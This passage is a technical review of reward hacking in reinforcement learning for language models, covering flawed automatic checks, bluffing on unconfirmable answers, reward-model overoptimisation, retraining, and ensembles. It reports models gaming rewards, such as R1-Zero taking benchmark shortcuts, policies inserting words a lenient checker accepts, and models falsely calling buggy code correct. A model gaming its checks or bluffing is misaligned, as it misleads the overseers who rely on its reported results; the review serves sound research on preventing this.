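The main objection to DeepSeek's position is that policies exploit automatic checks too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 multi-step computer tasks that could be completed honestly but also offered shortcuts. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained entirely with automatic checks, took shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, the highest rate of any model tested. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining, took them in 0.6%. The two models differ in everything that came after pretraining, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning alone caused the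 gap. It is still evidence against the idea that training with automatic checks keeps a model from exploiting loopholes.

Automatic checks also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of their errors. Rules that compare an answer with a reference mostly fail by rejecting correct answers, for example because of notation. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers recognise fewer than 60% of correct answers when the answers are less structured. Language models used as checkers tend instead to accept wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

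Tests for code also tend to be too lenient, because they cover only some inputs. On one standard set of programming problems, 15.3% of the solutions researchers sampled from a model passed the original tests but failed an extended set. Only about half of those solutions turned out to be wrong on inspection.

### Why random errors do little damage

Suppose a check accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction f of correct ones, and that these errors are random. A correct answer then earns 1 − f on average and a wrong one earns a. GRPO compares each response with the group's mean, so what matters is the gap between the two:

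J = 1 − a − f

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, correct answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong answers earn 0.1. The gap, J, is 0.6, which is smaller than the gap of 1 under a perfect check but still favours correct answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a simplified model of GRPO, training improves the policy when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and makes the policy worse when J is negative. Random errors that leave J positive therefore mainly affect the speed of learning.

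Experiments mostly agree. One study that Gupta and Joshi review reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so J was 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports losses of at most 2 points when up to 15% of groups had reversed rewards. But another model collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, even though J was higher, at 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final result if the number of training steps is fixed.

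Most real errors in a reward model are systematic. They depend on some feature of the response, and a policy can learn to produce that feature. A policy cannot learn to cause random errors, because nothing in the response makes them more likely.

### Errors that training can find

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added systematic errors to an otherwise perfect check on arithmetic problems. When the check rejected correct answers written in a certain way, the policy learned to write them differently and ended up almost as accurate as under the perfect check.

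Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the check accepted near misses, almost every response earned full reward by about step 50, and learning stalled because there were no score differences to learn from. Other versions of the check accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. With one word, the policy added it to mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under the perfect check. With another, the policy adopted a style of answering associated with the word, stating results without working them out, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

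The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues saw a complete collapse from an error that was very rare at the start of training. Accepting near misses on both sides of the right answer led to a plateau, while accepting them on only one side, which produced strictly fewer errors, could lead to a collapse. Training can reinforce a rewarded feature only if the policy occasionally produces it and the reward follows reliably. The policy did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time when a particular word appeared.

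*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reaches a similar result on tasks where a program can calculate the exact reward for every response. In every repeat of the experiment, training on an overly lenient check led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains how reward can rise while correctness falls. If a check accepts a fraction p of responses, and a fraction q of those are wrong, then the fraction of all responses that are both accepted and correct is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and q from 0.3 to 0.6, the reward increases by half, but the share of responses that are both accepted and correct falls from 42% to 36%.

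The process can reinforce itself, because the more wrong answers there are among the accepted ones, the more they shape the next update. In a simulation that began with q at 0.1, reward and correctness both improved. With q at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, as it does under a learned reward, and with q at 0.5 it fell from the start.

They also trained a small language model with a check that inspected only part of each answer. By the end, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Before this training, the model had seen examples of wrong answers that the check would accept, so the experiment does not show how easily a policy would discover them on its own.

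Such a failure cannot be detected from the training record. A policy's answers could pass the same check in two scenarios, one in which all the accepted answers are correct and another in which some are wrong. The prompts, responses and rewards would be identical, so no analysis of them could tell the two scenarios apart. The same is true of a fixed reward model. Additional information about correctness helps. When Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, the model got 95.2% of the test prompts right.

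### Bluffing where a check cannot reach

In some tasks, a program can confirm one answer but not the other. For example, a model reviewing a function can report a bug and give an input that makes the function fail, which a program can confirm by running it. If the model says the function is correct, passing tests cannot prove that claim. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when training teaches a model to bluff, meaning to give the unconfirmable answer even when it is false.

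Suppose a model receives a reward of b for saying that a function is correct, r for a confirmed bug and nothing for a failed attempt to show one. If its attempts on buggy functions succeed with probability p, trying to show the bug earns pr on average. Bluffing, or calling the buggy function correct, always earns b, so it earns more whenever b is greater than pr. For a model that succeeds 73.5% of the time, with r set to 1, setting b to 0.8 encourages bluffing, while setting it to 0.6 does not.

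This comparison predicted the results well. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing most of the time, though some came close early on. Most runs clearly below 1 did end that way. Slightly below 1, a model could still recover if it got better at showing bugs, which raised p, before it was bluffing most of the time. Rewarding confirmed bugs too heavily caused the opposite mistake. At pr/b = 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

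Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unconfirmed answers, so their results do not show how common the problem is in practice. On a logic task where a program could confirm both answers, rewarding only confirmed answers kept the model at least 90% honest throughout. In these experiments, the unchecked part of the reward caused the bluffing.

### Whether the problem is neural networks

DeepSeek's rule separates rewards by whether a neural network calculates them. The experiments on automatic checks suggest that it matters more whether training can find errors in the reward that favour the policy. Several results fit this distinction better than DeepSeek's.

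A rule-based check can have such errors. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies puzzles in which a model must infer a general rule from examples, and a program rather than a neural network scores its answers. One check tested only whether the answer gave the right result for each example, and models trained with it stopped looking for a general rule. A stricter check, which also tested the answer on equivalent versions of the puzzle, eliminated the behaviour.

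Some errors do no harm. In one study, the lenient programming tests described earlier inflated the training reward, but accuracy under better tests did not suffer, and the number of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi also report that a neural check that wrote out its verdicts was hacked during training, while one that only classified answers was not.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. The ByteDance team trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters on tasks ranging from programming to creative writing, and ranked three kinds of reward by how long test scores kept improving.

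| Reward | Typical tasks | When test scores stopped improving |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check, such as running code | Programming | Not during the run |
| Neural judge comparing the response with a known correct answer | Mathematics and logic | About step 2,800 |
| Ordinary reward model, or neural judge without a known answer | Creative writing and role play | About step 2,100, followed by a decline |

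In the last two rows, the same kind of neural judge lasted longer when it had a correct answer to compare with, so the lack of a known answer seems to matter as well as the use of a neural network. However, each kind of reward scored different tasks, and programming may have improved for longer because the model had more left to learn there. The experiment therefore cannot measure how much of the difference comes from the reward.

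In the same study, Shen and colleagues collected five million new prompts, and the judge scored the model's responses to about 90% of them above the reference answers. People who inspected the high-scoring responses found many that were worse than the references, and the worst reward hacking was in the responses with the highest scores. The researchers then kept only the tenth of the new prompts with the lowest scores and trained on programming and mathematics first. In human evaluations of the larger model, the overall score rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Like DeepSeek, they arranged the training so that performance on tasks with unreliable rewards would be near its peak when training ended.

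DeepSeek's rule is still a good rough guide, because exploitable errors are more common in learned rewards. A check that compares a number with a known answer can accept very few wrong answers. A reward model scores every possible text, usually with no upper limit, so a policy can keep searching for higher scores. Gupta and Joshi conclude that choosing rules for their resistance to hacking is sound. They add that replacing a rule with a language model is dangerous only if the policy can produce wrong answers that the model accepts. Their evidence comes from a narrow range of experiments. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used Qwen models, and few trained models exceeded 32 billion parameters.

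Rules are also easier to repair than reward models, which usually need new comparisons and more training to correct. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing a check on large numbers of generated inputs and fixing its defects before a policy can learn them in training. In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes to the test environment removed about 88% of the exploits without making the models less successful at the tasks.

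### The moving boundary of checkable tasks

The scope of DeepSeek's approach depends on how many tasks a program can mark. The reasoning data for R1 consisted of 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The science questions were all multiple choice, which makes the answers checkable, but choosing the right explanation from a list is a different skill from writing one. Guo and colleagues explain that they left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

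That difficulty applies to proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Software could already check proofs written in a formal language, but translating a long proof into one took experts years. Georges Gonthier's team finished translating the proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups, in 2012 after about six years of work. AI systems have since learned to write formal proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, trained by reinforcement learning with a proof checker, solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated them into a formal language. Egashira and colleagues list formal proofs among the areas where developers already use reinforcement learning with automatic checks extensively. A developer building a successor to R1 would therefore have much less reason to leave proofs out.

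Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Proof-checking software confirms that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but that statement may be a bad translation. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks for formal proof that recorded 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivially true and statements that nobody could prove. Experts can read each statement carefully for a few competition problems, but a training run may need many thousands of statements. If a language model translates them, its mistakes become errors in the reward.

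Rule-based rewards also become less reliable as answers become more free-form. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) compares a rule with a learned reward model on questions from mathematics and many other subjects. As the training data grew from 20,000 to 80,000 examples, average accuracy on the broader set of subjects fell from 26.2% to 18.0% with the rule but kept improving with the learned reward model. A strict ban on learned rewards can therefore give worse results when correct answers take many forms. The questions had known answers, so this result does not contradict the evidence against reward models that predict preferences.

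Some reliable checks are too slow to use. Tests for large software projects can take so long to run that Guo and colleagues used little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, and R1 was only slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 at them.

Developers currently combine several kinds of reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on the open model of the same name, describes using rules to score logic, code and instruction following, neural checks for science and mathematics, and, for everything else, a reward model that reasons before comparing responses. DeepSeek's later models also use reward models that write out their evaluations.

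Essays and advice still have no equivalent of a formal statement. Training a policy only on what a program can check, such as length and language, would not reward it for improving the argument. DeepSeek limits reinforcement learning on such tasks to a few hundred steps, and Guo and colleagues describe training for longer as an open challenge.

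## The case for retraining the reward model as the policy changes

DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its long reasoning runs partly because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. Many researchers think developers should retrain them anyway. In their view, learned rewards break down in long runs because the reward model stays frozen while the policy's responses grow less like the reward model's training data. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses should make its scores reliable again, at least for a while.

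Retraining the reward model could correct the sort of error found in the pleading summaries that Stiennon and colleagues printed. If labellers compared new summaries with and without "pls", they would probably choose the ones without it most of the time. A reward model trained on those choices would score "pls" lower, and the policy would stop gaining reward from it.

### One cycle of retraining

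The developers pause the run and have the current policy write two responses to each prompt in a set. People or a language model pick the better response in each pair. The developers then fit a new reward model to these choices, often together with comparisons from earlier rounds. They test the new model on fresh comparisons held out from the fitting. Accuracy on the old comparisons is a poor guide, because the old reward model did well on those too. Once the new model passes, they resume reinforcement learning from the current policy or an earlier copy of it.

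Retraining the reward model on comparisons between the policy's responses depends on those responses still varying. All eight of the overoptimised summaries contained "pls". The reward model cannot learn whether "pls" is good or bad from a comparison between two summaries that both contain it, so a developer who waits until then to retrain has to add comparisons from elsewhere.

### The predicted gain

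Gao and colleagues extended their formula for a single run to predict how much retraining helps. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k rounds of equal length, with a new reward model for each round. Every round covers a distance of d/k, so it gains

(d/k)(a − b·log(d/k))

Adding up k of these gains gives

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Without the last term, this is the formula for a single run, so retraining adds b·d·log k. In the earlier invented example, where a was 0.8 and b was 0.3, a single run had lost most of its gains by a distance of 12. The table shows what happens when the developer splits the same distance into rounds.

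| Rounds | Distance per round | Gain per round | Total gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.57 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.41 | 5.64 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.80 | 9.60 |

With four rounds, the policy stops each time well before the peak at 5.3, and the total is more than eight times that of the single run.

The formula cannot be right when the number of rounds, k, is large. With 1,000 rounds, it predicts a reward of 25.5 standard deviations, because it relies on the single-run formula at very short distances, where that formula fails. Gao and colleagues expect the prediction to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, which they did not determine.

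### Two doubtful assumptions

Later rounds will probably improve the policy less than the first, because the policy makes the easy improvements early. Gao and colleagues found that a policy that started out better gained less from optimisation. The prediction uses the same a and b in every round, so the fourth round improves the policy as much as the first. Suppose instead that a falls from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 over the four rounds, while b stays at 0.3. The gains are then 1.41, 0.81, 0.21 and −0.39. The total is 2.04 instead of 5.64, and the developer would have done better to stop after three rounds.

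Keeping b constant also requires more labels. Each new reward model has to be as accurate on the current policy's responses as the first one was on the original policy's, which probably takes about as many fresh comparisons. Four rounds would then use four times as many labels as the single run in the table. A fairer comparison would train the single run's reward model on four times as much data, and that run would also do better than the one in the table.

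The other assumption is that distances add up, so that four moves of 3 take the policy to 12. Because distance is the square root of KL divergence, each round covers 9 nats, but the policy ends up 144 nats from its starting point. Gao and colleagues based this assumption on their own runs, in which KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The assumption may fail when the reward changes between rounds. If the policy learns to write "pls" under one reward model and to stop under the next, it partly retraces its path. If it ended up at a distance of only 6, where a single run would have gained 1.57, the benefit of retraining in the example would be 4.07 instead of 4.99, which matters much less than a fall in a.

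### Early use at Anthropic and Meta

Developers were retraining reward models before anyone had studied the practice in a controlled way. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week, using fresh human feedback. According to Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Bai's team wanted to fix reward models that were unreliable at high scores, where they had little data. Training moves a policy towards those scores. For its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, Meta collected weekly batches of comparisons between responses written by its latest models, and trained a series of reward models on those comparisons.

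These projects show that a large company can run the cycle for months. The successive Llama 2 models are weak evidence about why the cycle helps, because each new version used more data as well as newer data.

### Four rounds in a controlled experiment

Wolf and colleagues ran the cycle four times with a gold reward model in place of labellers. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. They then trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning against it. They ran most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

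Retraining the reward model helped. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a distance of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances whichever way the comparisons were combined, as long as each round's policy started from the original model.

The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds. This could be due to quantity alone, since the pooled set held four times as much data by the end. But when Wolf and colleagues used only the latest 1,000 instructions, which kept the amount of data constant, the fourth round still did far better than the first. That is good evidence that fresh responses help in themselves. The experiment did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 instructions answered by the original policy, which would show whether a developer with a fixed labelling budget should collect the labels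 over several rounds or all at the start.

For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, as they would if a were falling. Every version still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had changed enough.

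### Starting again or carrying on

Wolf and colleagues tried three starting points for the policy in each new round, and the choice of starting point turned out to matter as much as the data.

| Starting point of each round | Result |
|---|---|
| The original model | Most reliable, with improvement in each round |
| The policy from the previous round | Average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four |
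| A blend of the previous round's starting and final parameters | Steady improvement on average, but no recovery in badly overoptimised runs |

Continuing from the previous policy, as the formula from Gao and colleagues assumes, did worst. A better reward model did not repair the damage that an earlier reward model had done to the policy. One reason is that long optimisation had made the policy's responses less varied, so reinforcement learning had few alternatives to reinforce.

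This does not refute the formula, because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps each round and often went far past the point where quality peaked. Under the formula, rounds should be short and end before that peak. Their result does show that a developer has to refit the reward model before the policy overoptimises, which requires knowing roughly when the peak will come.

Restarting from the original model after each refit avoids the damage but loses much of the benefit of a long run. Some of the most valuable changes in R1-Zero's training came after step 8,000. A developer who restarts has a better reward model but must repeat all 8,000 steps to reach the same stage. Bai and colleagues restarted in this way, so their success does not show that a single run can continue indefinitely if developers keep updating the reward model.

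### When the labels contain the same error

Retraining the reward model corrects an error only if the new labels are free of that error. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model both labelled the comparisons and measured the final quality, so no response could fool the labeller. Real labellers make mistakes that depend on the response, such as preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, as they may do. If the policy has learned to write confident wrong answers, the new comparisons will contain many of them, and retraining on those comparisons will reinforce the labellers' mistake in the reward model.

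Wang and colleagues object more generally that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. The danger seems greatest when a language model supplies the labels, because it may have learned from much the same text as the policy and the reward model. A developer can reduce the danger by having people check some of the comparisons, particularly those between high-scoring responses.

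### Updating the reward model at every step

Some researchers have tried to keep the reward model up to date without new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called R2M, which gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as well as the text of the response. A hidden state is a list of numbers that a language model computes for each token as it processes text. These states change as the policy changes, so they carry some information about how much it has changed.

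R2M adds a small module that learns which parts of the hidden states are useful for scoring. After each policy update, the algorithm trains only this module and the reward model's final layer, which outputs the score. For each prompt, it pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and treats the higher-scoring one as the winner. Late in a run, the responses become similar and their scores bunch together, so an extra term in the loss spreads out the scores within each group of responses.

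Huang and colleagues tested R2M on dialogue with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. They trained both with RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt. The table shows how often an automated judge preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response.

| Reward model | Dialogue (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Summaries |
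|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 22.6% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on preference pairs before the run | 32.2% | 67.3% |
| Only the final layer updated during the run | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| R2M without training the new module | 27.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

R2M did best on both tasks. Replacing the hidden states with random noise cut the dialogue result to 26.4%, so the states seem to matter. The reward model's accuracy on 1,024 held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. On summaries, however, both simpler ways of updating the reward model did worse than leaving it frozen, so updating a reward model can make training worse.

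R2M seems unlikely to correct an error like the one with "pls", because it adds no new information about what people want. If the pleading summary in a group has the highest score, the algorithm treats it as the winner and trains the reward model to score it higher still. The gain in accuracy suggests that hidden states help a reward model make better use of what it has already learned. But Huang and colleagues measured that gain on existing pairs from a public dataset, which may not resemble the responses of a heavily optimised policy.

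The runs were also short. The dialogue experiment used 51,200 responses (100 batches of 512), about a hundredth as many as R1-Zero's run. R2M is a promising way to get more from a reward model in a run of that length, but it is not yet known whether it delays the decline in a run of thousands of steps.

### Searching for errors before training

A developer can look for the reward model's errors before the policy finds them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's own scores to guide this search.

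REFORM searches for good responses with low scores and bad responses with high ones. To find the first kind, it starts with a policy trained to give good responses. At each step, it picks one of the policy's most probable tokens that leads to a low score while keeping the text fluent. The result should still be a good response, because every token was probable under a good policy. To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM trains a policy on reversed preferences, so that it favours bad responses, and picks tokens that raise the score.

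Each response that the reward model scores incorrectly becomes part of a new training pair with the correct label. Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of only 5% of the original pairs, choosing those that the reward model already predicted best because earlier work had found such pairs especially influential. On one dataset, this increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, compared with 340,296 for a rival method that recombines existing responses.

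They then altered test responses by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words or putting them in capitals. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary ones, although they did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With only 512 test pairs in each, these differences could easily be due to chance.

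REFORM needs no new human labels, but its automatic labels are only as good as the policies that write the responses. If the supposedly good policy writes a bad response, the reward model learns to score it highly. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could check the new pairs, but they acknowledge that no search of this kind can find every error. A policy trained for thousands of steps searches much longer than REFORM does, and it may reach kinds of response that neither search policy would write. Their own reinforcement learning runs used early stopping, so the results do not show how much longer a developer could safely train. The method looks most useful before a run, since it removes some of the errors that are easiest to find with little effort.

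### What retraining costs

DeepSeek's published costs do not show whether retraining the reward model is too expensive, because they give no figure for training a reward model, let alone retraining one. Guo and colleagues put the cost of training R1 at 147,000 GPU hours, or 294,000 dollars at an assumed rental price of 2 dollars per hour. Of these hours, 101,000 went on R1-Zero, 5,000 on creating examples for the model to imitate and 41,000 on R1 itself.

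The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint (2025) describes a helpfulness reward model with the same architecture as R1, plus an output for the score. It learned from 66,000 pairs, or 132,000 responses. The R1-Zero run generated and learned from about 5.3 million responses, 40 times as many. As a rough estimate, then, refitting the reward model a few times during such a run would add only modestly to the total computation. Refitting all of it after every policy update would take far more computation. Huang and colleagues call that "computationally prohibitive" and designed R2M to avoid it.

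Restarting the policy costs much more than refitting the reward model. If a developer trained a policy four times, each time for as long as R1-Zero, the three extra runs would take 303,000 GPU hours, or $606,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price.

Refitting the reward model also takes more memory than scoring with it, because refitting needs space for gradients and the optimiser's state as well as the parameters. A model with R1's architecture has 671 billion parameters, which alone occupy about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each. DeepSeek's system loads the reward model into GPU memory to score a batch of responses, then moves it out to make room for training the policy. After each refit, the developer must distribute the new version to every machine that scores responses and make sure none still uses the old one.

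When people supply the labels, labelling is probably the largest cost. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelling even for very short summaries, and every round of retraining needs new labels. DeepSeek's language-model judge made at least 264,000 judgments, four for each pair the company kept.

Human labels also take time to collect. R1-Zero's run occupied 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or just over eight days. If the developer refitted the reward model three times and waited a week for labels each time, the run would take more than four weeks. Leaving the GPUs idle for a single week would waste 86,000 GPU hours, nearly as much as the whole run used. While the labels come in, a developer can use the GPUs for other work, or keep training the policy against the old reward model and risk overoptimising it.

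Each new reward model also has its own scale, so the same response might score 1 under the old model and 4 under the new one. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the proxies' scores using held-out labels. Without such corrections, a jump in the reward after a refit does not show whether quality has changed. If the spread of the scores doubles and the training algorithm does not normalise them, a KL penalty with the same weight becomes half as strong relative to the reward.

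Settings that worked for one reward model may not suit the next, so the developer has to tune and evaluate again after each refit. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with small models, which took about 35 hours on one GPU, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18. They scored responses to 2,000 instructions every 300 steps, or about 160,000 responses in total. Human raters would need about 2,700 hours to score that many at a minute each.

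## The case for ensembles of reward models

Retraining corrects a reward model with new labels, which cost money and hold up the run. An ensemble instead gets more out of the labels a developer already has. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons and combines their scores, hoping that the models make different mistakes. If one reward model in five overrates "pls", adding the word raises the average score only a fifth as much as it raises that model's own score, so the policy gains less by adding it. The method works only to the extent that the mistakes differ. Early experiments suggested that they differ a good deal, but later ones have been less encouraging.

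### Three ways of combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several scores into one reward:

- Mean: the average of the scores.
- Worst case: the lowest of the scores.
- Uncertainty-weighted: the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five reward models score two responses, and one of the models badly overrates response B (the numbers are invented).

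| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 4.2 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Taking the mean gives B the higher reward, because one large error can outweigh four sensible scores. The other two rules, which are both conservative objectives, give A the higher reward. Some conservative objectives don't use an ensemble.

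Both conservative rules need scores with a common zero point, which training on comparisons does not provide. If one model in the ensemble scores every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, its score is always the minimum, so the worst-case rule uses only that model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

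### Early results with a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues used open models to repeat the experiment by Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. Five proxy reward models were trained on the same labels, and each had 44 million parameters in the main experiments. They differed only in random seed, which determined the order of the data and the starting values of the output layer. In a second set of runs, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

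With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, all three rules beat a single reward model. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, quality still eventually declined under the mean, while the conservative rules showed no decline.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps, the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which barely reduced quality. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

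With noisy labels, the variance of the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean, as the policy found responses that some models overrated and others did not. With a variance penalty in the reward, the variance grew by only about 20%. Increasing the ensemble from three models to four clearly improved results, but adding a fifth helped little.

Random flips are a mild test of ensembles because, unlike the systematic mistakes of human labellers, they cannot bias all five models in the same way. The near-complete success of ensembles in these results may therefore not carry over to human labels.

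### Errors that every member learned

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, and also varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble, one with members from different pretraining runs and one with members that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning.

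All 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but their scores diverged once a policy began optimising against them. Two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first among the same 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, including about responses that models from other runs scored poorly.

Ensembles with varied pretraining did better than ensembles with varied fine-tuning or single models. On Reddit summaries, a larger reward model rated the summary chosen by best-of-n above the starting policy's 90% of the time when the scores used for choosing came from an ensemble with varied pretraining, 87.3% with varied fine-tuning and 85.3% with a single model. In reinforcement learning, quality declined most often with single models and least often with varied pretraining. The rule for combining scores mattered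 much less than the choice of members, and the plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it.

But Eisenstein and colleagues also found five habits that policies picked up even when they trained against the most varied ensembles.

| Task | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Write answers as lists, in about 50% of cases, compared with about 8% in the preference data |
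| Reddit summaries | Write summaries twice as long |
| Reddit summaries | Copy much more of the original post |
| Summaries rewarded for factual accuracy | Write very short summaries |
| Summaries rewarded for factual accuracy | Leave out numbers |

Each habit has some basis in the task. In the Reddit data, labellers preferred slightly longer summaries, and a summary without numbers cannot get a number wrong. All five members learned these patterns but not where they stop holding. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that disagreement within an ensemble tends to be useful for borderline cases that resemble the training data. Far from that data, the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and the variance of their scores then does not reveal the error. Varied pretraining cannot fully fix this, because the members still learn from the same comparisons.

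### Averaging the networks themselves

A developer can also average the parameters of several reward models and score responses with the resulting single network. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind did this in *WARM* with up to ten reward models, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model but with different data orders, learning rates and starting checkpoints.

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network can be combined by averaging their parameters, because fine-tuning changes each copy's parameters only slightly. Averaging two unrelated networks normally produces a useless model, because they store what they have learned in different places. The averaged reward model is at least as accurate as its members are on average, and takes no more compute to run than one of them.

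Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging parameters also filters out quirks better than averaging scores. In a simplified two-layer model, if a fraction p of training runs learn to use some feature of the text, that feature has a weight proportional to p in the averaged scores and to p² in the averaged network. A quirk that one run in five picks up therefore keeps a weight of 0.2 when scores are averaged, but only 0.04 when parameters are averaged. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, the averaged network memorised fewer of the wrong ones and did better on unfamiliar summaries. But an error that every run learns has p = 1, so it keeps its full weight under both methods.

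In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, a policy trained with the averaged network beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The language model that judged these comparisons had also labelled the training data, so its biases count as quality in that figure. Scores from a separate, larger reward model rose during training and then collapsed. Averaging more networks raised the peak and delayed the collapse, but even averaging ten did not prevent it.

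Ramé and colleagues' method can average only networks that share the same pretraining, so it also rules out the variety in pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

### What correlated errors cost

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble loses when its members make similar mistakes. Suppose J reward models have errors e₁ to e_J, each with an average of zero and a variance of σ², and that the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The error of the mean score is the sum of these errors divided by J. The variance of the sum contains J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², and dividing the sum by J divides its variance by J²:

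variance of the mean's error = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] ÷ J² = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

If the models' errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/J. In general, J correlated models reduce the variance as much as J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models would. With J = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is σ² × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6σ², so five models are equivalent to 5 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.67 independent ones. As J grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/ρ, so when ρ = 0.5, an ensemble of any size reduces the variance less than two independent models would.

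| Correlation ρ | Worth of 5 models | Worth of 20 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
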